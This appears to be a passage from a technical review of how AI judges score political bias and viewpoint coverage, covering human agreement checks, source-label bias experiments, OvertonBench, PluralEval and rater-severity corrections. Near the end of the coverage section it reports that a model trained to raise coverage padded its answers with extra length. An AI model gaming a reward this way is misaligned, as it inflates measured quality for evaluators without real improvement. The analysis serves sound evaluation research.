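A judge that ignores names can still give wrong scores, so Abboud and colleagues also compared the judges with people. Two master's students in language processing scored 50 pairs with the same rubric, without seeing the AI scores. Half of the pairs were a uniform sample, drawn evenly across models and tasks. The other half were the pairs on which the two AI judges disagreed most. These are the quadratically weighted kappas, with 95% intervals where Abboud and colleagues give them:

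| Sample | Between the two annotators | Claude and the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 25 uniform pairs | 0.81 (0.65 to 0.89) | 0.69 (0.34 to 0.81) |
| 25 disputed pairs | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All 50 pairs | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.83) | 0.50 |

On the uniform pairs, Claude looks almost as good as a third annotator, but the interval is wide, and its true kappa could be anywhere from a poor 0.34 to the annotators' 0.81. Halving this margin of error would take about 100 pairs. The disputed sample is equally small and has no published interval, so its 0.24 is only a rough sign of low agreement.

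The disputed pairs still reveal a difference between the two AI judges that the uniform pairs don't. On the uniform pairs, Claude and GLM-4.7 have similar kappas, 0.69 and 0.66, so checking only a uniform sample would have given no reason to prefer either judge. Over all 50 pairs, their kappas are 0.50 and 0.33. The two annotators still agreed reasonably well on the disputed pairs, so those pairs weren't hopelessly ambiguous.

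The selection puts the judges at a disadvantage. If Claude and GLM-4.7 give a pair very different scores, at least one of them must be far from any person's score, whereas nothing in the selection makes the two annotators disagree. The 0.24 therefore doesn't estimate how Claude does on difficult pairs in general. The 0.50 for all 50 pairs is also hard to use, because the researchers chose the mix of pairs. Reporting the two halves separately, as Abboud and colleagues do, is better than combining them.

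*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared its three AI judges with human raters only on hard cases. The judges had placed chatbot answers on a scale from far left to far right, and three people rated 100 answers from the experimental condition in which the judges agreed least. The average AI and human ratings had a correlation of 0.63. There was no ordinary sample for comparison, so we can't tell how much better the judges do on other answers.

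The annotators in the conflict study saw the real country names. When they and Claude both thought that a pair favoured one country, they named the same country 96% of the time, but they could have agreed because they shared preconceptions. A second group of people reading the masked answers would have tested that.

### The same text under another name

Other experiments change only the stated author of a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or a language model.

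When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. It fell for all four models when the author was given as "a person from China". The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one example, it scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

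A general dislike of Chinese authors doesn't explain all the results. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a case for universal public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a statement by the views they expect its author to hold. They also mention that training on sensitive topics could have produced the effect. The models were from early 2025, and they rated their agreement with statements rather than grading quality by a rubric.

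Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered test of newer models with partisan sources, in which the models rated the strength of an argument from 0 to 1. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about AI policy, each attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and to College Republicans:

| Argument | From CODEPINK | From College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
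| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

GPT-6 Sol rated the national security argument lower under the CODEPINK label than under the Republican one, but rated the civil rights argument almost the same under both. A general preference for Republicans would have produced a similar gap on both arguments, and a weaker national security argument would have lost points under both labels, so the effect must depend on the combination of source and content. Testing only the civil rights argument would have missed this effect. The test had no version without a source, so it can't show whether the CODEPINK label lowered the rating or the Republican label raised it. Claude Sonnet 5 also showed sizeable effects of this kind on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o stayed below Loi's threshold on every pair of sources tested.

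Party names have affected models' answers in other tasks too. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small or older models to vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, attributing each motion to every party in turn. Support fell most consistently when motions were attributed to right-wing parties, though Llama 2 often became more supportive whichever party was named.

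A language model's name can bias an AI judge as a party label can. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models assess lists of story requirements that models had picked from a common pool, so writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. Judges gave higher scores to lists labelled as their own and lower scores to lists labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that label effects vary with the document. A rival's label raised Claude's score for one text and lowered Gemini's for another. Evaluators can remove model names, including those in file names, with almost no effort, and should do so before an AI judge sees the answers.

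### What masking cannot do

The inheritance tax answer names no country, party or author that could be hidden from the judge. The judge can still tell from the first sentence which side the answer supports.

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had a language model play citizens with different values and react to 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. It rated each post from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), first without a name and then under each leader's name. Adding a name lowered support by 0.10 for the Socialist Pedro Sánchez and the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal of the radical right. But without names, Sánchez's posts averaged 0.47 and Abascal's −0.35, a gap of 0.82 that is far larger than the effect of any name. The gap may reflect Abascal's positions, his tone, or the model identifying him from the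 text. Masking can't separate these explanations, because all three can affect the ratings even when the name is hidden.

An AI judge faces the same difficulty, although grading by a rubric is a different task from role-playing citizens. If the judge marks down right-leaning arguments because of what they argue, masked and unmasked scores will be equally biased. A small difference between the two sets of scores is therefore evidence only that names don't affect the grading, not that the judge is unbiased.

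The next step would be to reverse the argument itself, but it is hard to do that without also changing the answer's quality. A case for taxing inheritances might rest on figures about concentrated wealth. Changing "should" to "should not" would leave those figures supporting the wrong conclusion, so a fair judge would score the new version lower. A proper case against the tax needs different evidence and reasoning, and someone then has to decide whether the two answers are equally good, as with anchor pairs. Swapping works best when either side could have done the same thing, such as bombing another country or breaking a campaign finance law. Even then, the swap may create an implausible story, as happened with the rejected premises in the conflict study.

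The name of a source can also be relevant evidence. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) had four older models decide whether 200 Austrian policy statements were positive or negative about immigration. A "negative" label was 17 percentage points more likely when a statement carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party than when it had no party name. One of the statements promises "a modern and objective immigration policy". Knowing which party wrote that helps a reader interpret it, and the human coders in the original experiment also reacted to the far-right label. The shift is a bias if the task is to label what the words mean on their own, but hiding the name removes evidence if the task is to work out what the party intends.

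A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, published by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, advises users to run a question with and without the source and to treat a changed result as a likely sign of bias. Loi argues that ignoring sources is a policy that also needs defending. When readers can't check a claim, it matters who makes it, and a conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may deserve extra credit for going against its usual position. Loi wants judges to count that credit toward the source's credibility, separately from the strength of the argument. An AI judge can do this by giving two scores. It can grade the argument with the source hidden, then see the name and grade how far to trust the claims that the answer doesn't prove.

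## An AI judge of viewpoint coverage

An answer can treat two opposing sides equally and still ignore what many people think. Some people want a higher inheritance tax and others want to abolish it, but others would tax only very large estates or exempt family farms. Viewpoint coverage is the share of people's views on a question that an answer represents. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it with a survey and then tested whether an AI judge could replace the people surveyed. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.

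### How OvertonBench counts views

The survey had 1,208 participants, who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each answered three of 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question. Fifteen questions were political and 45 were mostly about personal values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Participants first wrote a short opinion. They then read answers from eight chatbots and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten opinions from other people.

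A clustering algorithm sorts the participants into groups that voted alike, and each group counts as one view. An answer covers a view if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4. For a model M and a question x:

coverage(M, x) = number of views that M's answer covers / number of views on x

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the share of participants who hold it, so leaving out a rare view lowers the score less than leaving out a common one.

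One question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The participants formed six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: people who wanted stricter gun laws (about 61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (about 5%). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05, or 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

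Some groups are very small. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight views, for a coverage of 0.50, but only 6.8% of participants held those four views. That is four of about 60 people, so apparently only one person held each of those views.

The paper defines a view as covered when most of its holders feel represented, but it calculates coverage from their average rating, which is stricter. If three people give ratings of 5, 5 and 1, most of them feel represented, but their average is 3.7 and the view doesn't count. Because of the cut-off, the score also depends on how severely the participants rate. A group whose members rarely give more than a 3 will count as unrepresented whatever the chatbot writes.

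Across all 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42, and only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. The score would be just 0.69 even if a view counted as covered when any of the eight answers included it. The ranking depends heavily on the questions. On the political ones, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the others DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini seventh. In an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini came first overall.

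### What the judge adds to a person's other ratings

Surveying people again for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings. To predict how a participant would rate one chatbot's answer, the judge gets the answer, the participant's written opinion and the participant's ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. They tested it on the 15 political questions, against two simple methods that need no AI judge:

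| Method | Average error (points on the 1–5 scale) | Rank correlation with actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of the participant's other seven ratings | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Participant's rating of the most similar answer | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The judge's advantage is small but probably real, since the margins of error are only 0.01 to 0.02 points. Compared with copying the rating of the most similar answer, the judge was equally accurate in 59% of cases, more accurate in about 23% and less accurate in about 18%.

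The average of someone's other ratings probably predicts well because some lenient participants give every answer a 4 or a 5, and because the eight answers to a question are often alike. Neither fact helps to compare models, since a lenient participant is lenient with all eight answers.

The simple average ranks the models backwards. Suppose one model gets an average rating of 4.0 and the other seven get 3.0 each. The method predicts 3.0 for the best model, by averaging the seven others, and 3.14 for each of the rest, by averaging six 3s and one 4. A method can therefore have an error of 0.70 and still put the best model last, so the judge's error of 0.66 is weak evidence of how well it compares models.

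A pilot study suggests that the judge also relies mostly on the other ratings. On a sample of 250 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 1.05 when given only the participant's written opinion, 0.59 when given only the seven other ratings, and 0.64 when given both. The difference between 0.59 and 0.64 may be due to chance in a sample this small, but the written opinion added little to the other ratings.

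Some of the judge's accuracy may come from participants' opinions as well as their leniency. Someone who gave a 5 to an answer in favour of gun control and a 1 to an answer against it has revealed an opinion that the judge can use. To separate opinion from leniency, researchers could subtract each participant's average from that person's ratings and test how well the judge predicts what is left. A facet model would do something similar by estimating a severity for each participant.

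The judge also needs ratings from the survey. It can extend existing ratings to a new chatbot, but a new question has no ratings for it to use.

### Recalculating the rank correlation of 0.88

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report in the paper's abstract and on the project page that the judge's scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. This figure is an average over eight runs, none of which ranked all eight models by the judge's scores alone. In each run, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and compared the resulting ranking with the original one.

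The paper also gives the judge's score for each model, so we can rank all eight by those scores instead:

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
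| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 62, so the rank correlation (Spearman's) is

1 − 6 × 62 / (8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.26

This is a calculation from the published table, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report it. Two checks support it. Replacing one score at a time in the table and averaging the eight correlations gives 0.89, almost the same as the published 0.88. The judge's ranks also match the paper's count of how many of the best models the judge finds: one of the top two, three of the top four and five of the top six.

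The one-at-a-time method gives almost any judge a high correlation, because it changes only one of the eight scores at a time. If the replaced model were ranked at random, the average correlation would still be 0.84. A judge that gave every model the same score, equal to the human average of 0.277, would get 0.94, higher than Gemini's.

The paper also reports an average error of about 0.01 in its estimates for the models, but that figure again includes the seven models whose ratings stayed the same. In the table, the judge's scores are off by 0.046 on average, about as much as the human scores vary between models (standard deviation 0.04).

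The signs in the difference column of the paper's table are reversed. The column is labeled "Human – Predicted", but it lists −0.059 for o4-mini, whose human score is 0.059 higher than the prediction.

The 0.26 correlation is very uncertain. With only eight models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, and excluding Claude raises the correlation to 0.68. The human ranking is also uncertain, because only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed significantly from the average on these 15 questions. The judge may therefore rank models better than 0.26 suggests, but the published 0.88 is hardly evidence that it does.

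Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the judge to narrow many candidate models down to between four and six, which people would then rate. The judge found five of the top six models out of eight, only one more than the minimum possible, because any two lists of six from the same eight models share at least four. This test can't show whether the judge would be more or less useful with a much longer list of candidates.

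The judge also scored three newer models, which were ranked alongside the original eight using the human scores for those eight. Grok 4 came second with 0.348, and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 0.188. Grok 4's rank could easily be due to judge error, since the judge overrated Claude by 0.103 and underrated GPT-4.1 by 0.071. Gemini 3 Pro's low score gives no sign that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, favours models from its own family.

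### Errors by political party

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether the judge predicts some people's ratings less accurately than others'. They found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. The average error differed between supporters of different parties (p = 0.004), but party explained only 0.15% of the variation in errors. When they squared the errors, which gives large ones more weight, the difference between parties was no longer significant.

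This result is encouraging about accuracy, but it doesn't rule out ideological bias, because the test measures the size of prediction errors and not their direction. Suppose the judge predicts ratings 0.3 points too high for every Democrat and 0.3 too low for every Republican. The average absolute error is 0.3 for both parties, so the test shows no difference. But a Republican group whose real average is 4.1 gets 3.8 and counts as unrepresented, while a Democratic group at 3.8 gets 4.1 and counts as represented. Comparing the average signed error between parties would reveal this bias, and the researchers already have the ratings and predictions needed to do so.

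### Why a neutral answer can have low coverage

Coverage and perceived neutrality measure different things. Suppose half of the participants support a higher inheritance tax and half oppose it, and they rate three answers:

| Answer | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the issue is complex and both sides have a point | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Argues only for the tax | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
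| Gives a full case for each side | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The first and third answers are both neutral, but one has the lowest possible coverage and the other the highest. The one-sided answer has more coverage than the vague neutral one because a view counts only if its holders' average reaches 4.

This could affect the real scores. A model whose answers satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted OvertonScore of 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored less than that, and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.53. On the gun control question, o4-mini covered the majority that wants stricter laws, while the other models covered no group. Perhaps o4-mini's answer leaned towards stricter laws, but it may also have explained the majority's reasons better.

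Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings of perceived slant from a Stanford study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. For the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, coverage and perceived neutrality had a correlation of −0.41, so the models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer views. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and was the second most slanted model in the Stanford ranking. With only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5, so there may be no general trade-off. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute the pattern to generic centrist answers, which look neutral but leave out minority views. They add that an answer presenting several views may look biased next to a blander one.

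A company therefore can't use a high neutrality score as evidence of coverage. High coverage also doesn't show that an answer treats the sides equally. An answer that covered six of eight views, five left-leaning and one right-leaning, would have a coverage of 0.75.

### Matching claims instead of asking people

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage without a survey. Its method, PluralEval, collects views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. It splits the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same view, and summarizes each group. An AI judge then decides whether a chatbot's answers contain each view. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs, because the chatbots left out opposing views.

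Two people checked the judge on 100 pairs, each consisting of a view and a chatbot's text. The judge agreed with the two people on 80% of the pairs, according to the public peer-review discussion of the paper by Mundada and colleagues. Most of its errors were lenient ones, in which it accepted a text that was on the same topic as the view but made a subtly different point. For example, the judge might accept "inheritance tax hurts family businesses" as covering the view that family businesses should be exempt from the tax.

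Mundada and colleagues reply that this leniency applies to all models, so comparisons between them still hold. The comparisons hold only if the judge is equally lenient with every model. But a chatbot that mentions many topics vaguely would probably benefit more than one that states a few views precisely.

The leniency inflates the scores themselves. If the judge called 50 of the 100 pairs matches and all 20 of its errors were false matches, only 30 of those 50 matches were correct. At that rate, a published coverage of 50% would really be 30%.

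*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, finds that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. They also misclassify concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. An AI judge with these weaknesses might count a view as covered when the answer mentions it only to dismiss it.

One reviewer of PluralEval objected that nobody had tested whether higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues answered that this would be difficult because raters would need to know every view in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this by asking people only whether an answer represents their own view. Another reviewer pointed out that PluralEval counts the views across several answers to the same question, while a user normally reads only one answer.

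### How a reworded prompt changed the measurement

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present many views in a single answer. They tested the models on the OvertonBench questions but changed the judge's instructions. The original judge predicts how well the whole answer represents a participant's view. The new one looks for at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's written opinion, and is told not to lower the score just because the answer also contains others.

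Suppose an answer about inheritance tax gives ten views one sentence each. Someone who wants to abolish the tax might give the answer a 2 or a 3 for representation because only one sentence expresses their view, while the new judge could give it a 4 because the view is clearly there. Both scores are legitimate, but the person's score measures whether people feel represented, and the judge's measures whether the answer includes their view. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call their version an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

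On the political questions, a trained model with only three billion parameters scored 0.387 in the new setting, higher than any of the eight much larger models in the original human study. This doesn't show that people would feel better represented by the small model, because scores from the two settings aren't directly comparable. Comparisons within the new setting are more meaningful. In that setting, training raised the small model's score on the political questions from 0.343 to 0.387, while GPT-5.4, instructed to discuss several perspectives, scored 0.376.

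Fu and colleagues' judge also gets less information. Its instructions include the participant's written opinion but not their ratings of other answers, which improved predictions most in the original pilot. Adding those ratings to the written opinion reduced the error of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Fu and colleagues use as a judge, from 0.94 to 0.64. Those errors are for predicting felt representation, so they don't measure how well the judge detects whether an answer includes a view. Asking participants whether each answer contains their view would test that.

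### Who decides which views count

The three measurements differ in who supplies the views and in what it takes to cover one:

| Measurement | Source of the views | An answer covers a view if |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | Survey participants who vote alike | The holders' average rating, actual or predicted, is at least 4 |
| PluralEval | Claims in Reddit comments | An AI judge finds the view in it |
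| OvertonBench as adjusted by Fu and colleagues | The same survey participants | An AI judge's scores for how well it matches the holders' written opinions average at least 4 |

Each source leaves out some people's views. OvertonBench covers only English-speaking people in the US, so a view that is common in India but rare in America hardly counts. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to that platform. For training, Fu and colleagues used a list of perspectives that a language model had written and people had checked, so the checkers could not approve a view that the model had left out.

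Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by language models. When instructed to write as different people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers discussed. But every model's coverage was considerably lower for perspectives than for topics. For example, a chatbot may mention family farms in nearly every answer about inheritance tax without ever saying that they should be exempt.

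Splitting one view into two can change a coverage score even though nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose there are four views on the inheritance tax and an answer covers one of them, so its coverage is 0.25. If researchers split that view into "tax large estates to reduce inequality" and "tax large estates to fund schools", and the answer covers both, its coverage rises to 2/5, or 0.40. Weighting each view by its number of holders prevents this, because the two halves together have the same weight as the original view. But a chatbot can then ignore small minorities with little effect on its score, so it makes sense to report both weighted and unweighted coverage, as OvertonBench does.

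Language models often write lists that contain duplicates. When Fu and colleagues filtered their training data, about half of the 31,028 situations had at least one perspective that repeated another. Many of the remaining perspectives are reasons rather than positions. For a situation about playing video games when there is no work to do, their trained model listed happiness, work-life balance, autonomy and a right to leisure. One person could accept all of these, so covering ten such reasons is not the same as representing ten groups of people who disagree.

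High coverage can also come from listing everything imaginable. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that coverage must therefore be paired with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold:

coverage = views that are both held and in the answer / views that people hold

validity = views that are both held and in the answer / views in the answer

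Suppose people hold six views on the inheritance tax. One answer presents four of them and no others, so its coverage is 0.67 and its validity is 1. Another answer presents twelve views, but people hold only five of them. Its coverage is higher, at 0.83, but its validity is only 0.42, and a reader would wrongly conclude that seven views nobody holds are part of the debate.

The OvertonScore has no such check, although invented views may annoy participants and lower their ratings. PluralEval can calculate validity as well as coverage, since its judge matches views in both directions, but a lenient judge will inflate both. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* similarly measures how often a model's answers stay within the range of human responses and how much of that range they cover.

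The risk grows when developers train models to raise coverage. Fu and colleagues rewarded their model for matching the reference views and added a smaller reward for keeping its perspectives distinct. Without the second reward, the answers kept getting longer during training, and they interpret the added length as padding to increase coverage.

Validity scores have their own weakness, because a survey can miss views that people hold. If 2% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people will include none of them about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). An unmatched view may therefore be a real minority position rather than an invention. Researchers can check this by showing the unmatched views to a second, larger group and asking whether anyone agrees.

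## Human raters as the standard for calibration

Calibration moves an AI judge's scores towards human scores, including any errors in them. If the human raters score right-leaning answers one point too low, a perfectly calibrated judge will do the same. Someone who rates an answer about inheritance tax may be strict or lenient, like any essay examiner, but probably also has an opinion on the tax that could affect the score.

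### What Americans see as slanted

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge chatbots' politics. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people the answers without the models' names. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 per person. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the three researchers' slant ratings with viewpoint coverage.

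*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two models' answers to one of the study's questions, whether the US should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer favoured abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. They saw a Google model's answer as neutral. It gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

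On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did for seven of the eight. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models, however, were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Hall describes a newer round, from late summer 2025, in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. This agreement is good evidence that the direction of the slant isn't just a Republican perception, because Democrats should have found left-leaning answers neutral if people simply called their own views neutral.

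The measured slant depends on who rates the answer. Suppose Republicans place an answer 0.4 to the left of neutral on a scale from −1 to 1, and Democrats place it 0.1 to the left. The average slant is 0.25 on a panel with equal numbers of each, but 0.16 on a panel that is 80% Democratic and 20% Republican. An AI judge calibrated on the second panel would score such answers as closer to neutral than one calibrated on the first.

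In the later round, each party also gave higher quality ratings to answers slanted towards its own side than the other party did. This is differential severity in the human raters, and any AI judge calibrated on one party's scores would reproduce it. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest, so a panel drawn from both parties would still have some agreement about what makes a good answer.

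Perceived slant is also different from unfairness. Hall concedes that a correct answer may not look neutral, and that some facts and principles may matter more than how slanted people find them. A neutral tone can favour the status quo. The study's questions were mostly about values, which makes perceptions a more reasonable standard than they would be for questions about vaccine safety.

### Raters' politics in other labels

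Raters' politics also affects how they label toxic and hostile comments. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans, Democrats and independents used the same guidelines to label the same comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. They often disagreed about which comments were positive towards LGBTQ+ people, and this disagreement depended more on the raters' political leaning than on their sexual orientation. Models trained on these labels agreed with each other more than the human groups did, but still showed some of the political difference.

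Other group differences don't follow a simple rule. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that members of the group being discussed gave higher toxicity ratings than outsiders only for comments about Asian people. For comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher ratings. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues had found the opposite for Black raters in the hate speech corpus. A correction that assumed group members are always more sensitive would therefore make some labels worse.

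Most datasets have too few raters to show how raters' backgrounds affect their labels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity labels to raters' ethnicity and gender, but identifies only one dataset with many raters per item. *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual toxicity dataset, lists its annotators' politics. They include a left-wing liberal and a social liberal whose native language is Dutch, and a native speaker of Spanish and English who leans conservative. With so few annotators, nobody can separate the effect of a rater's politics from that of the language.

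Cleaning up human labels by removing raters who often disagree with the majority could remove both Republicans from a panel of eight Democrats and two Republicans. Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters who differ in severity should give the same comment different ratings. They want each rater to be consistent, so that a model can estimate that rater's severity. Low agreement doesn't necessarily bias the average. Giorgi and colleagues found cases in which annotators disagreed a lot but their errors balanced out.

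### Correcting the human labels first

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used a facet model to remove differences in rater severity from human labels. It reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models and two baselines, one of them human-written. Fifteen trained raters had scored accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. Their agreement was modest, with weighted kappas from 0.31 to 0.50.

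The facet model estimated a severity and a separate set of scale steps for each rater, so that it could detect central tendency, the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale. A rater with this habit gives a 7 only to an unusually good summary and a 1 only to an unusually bad one, which spreads that rater's steps apart. Three raters were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale.

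The correction changed which model ranked first. By raw average, a model called T5 ranked first, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores had misrepresented the models because some models had harsher raters.

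That conclusion calls for caution. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a severe rater who marks down all 19 hardly changes their order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate facet model for each source of summaries, because they couldn't estimate a single model that included the source. Separate models have separate zero points unless something links them. Part of the new ranking may therefore come from how the models were fitted, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

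The correction would matter more if different raters scored different answers. Suppose one rater scores everything a point lower than another, and gets 80% of the right-leaning answers and 20% of the left-leaning ones. Right-leaning answers then lose 0.8 points on average and left-leaning ones 0.2. An AI judge calibrated on these scores would acquire a 0.6-point slant against right-leaning answers, although neither rater favors either side. A facet model can remove this slant if both raters score enough of the same answers. Assigning answers to raters at random would largely prevent it.

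Neither remedy removes a preference that all the raters share.

### People and AI judges find different items hard

Even with corrected labels, evaluators need to know which answers an AI judge is likely to get wrong. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* suggests that these are not generally the ones people find hard. The study measured difficulty by the average size of the residuals. Across 6,400 combinations of a summary and a criterion, the correlation between difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI judges was only 0.145.

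Of these combinations, 23.3% were easy for people but hard for the AI judges. Half of the combinations count as hard for each group, so the share would be 25% if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. Knowing that people find a combination easy therefore barely helps predict whether the AI judges will.

The mismatch doesn't seem to come from weak models or untrained raters. When the researchers kept only the expert raters and the larger AI judges, the two groups agreed much better about quality, but their rank correlation for difficulty was only 0.09. Measurement noise probably lowers these figures, since each difficulty estimate averages only a few ratings. The larger judges were also small by current standards, and they rated news summaries rather than political answers.

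The researchers could partly predict which items were easy for people but hard for AI judges from features such as length and the number of digits. Their predictions scored 0.63 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, which is too weak for choosing which answers people should check. It's safer to have people label a random sample of the answers that the judge will grade.

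### Correcting error rates separately for each side

For numerical scores, evaluators can use a small human-scored sample to estimate an offset, as with the student essays. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is biased, they can instead use the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of biased answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of fair answers it passes.

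The judge's flags consist of biased answers it caught and fair answers it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

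Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. The "true rate" is the rate the human raters would have reported if they had labelled everything.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 right-leaning and 1,000 left-leaning answers, and 10% on each side are biased. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for right-leaning answers, and 0.7 and 0.95 for left-leaning ones:

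| | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 100 | 100 |
| Biased answers that the judge flags | 90 | 70 |
| Fair answers that the judge flags | 180 | 45 |
| Observed rate | 27% | 11.5% |
| Corrected with that side's error rates | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 21.5% | −1.5% |

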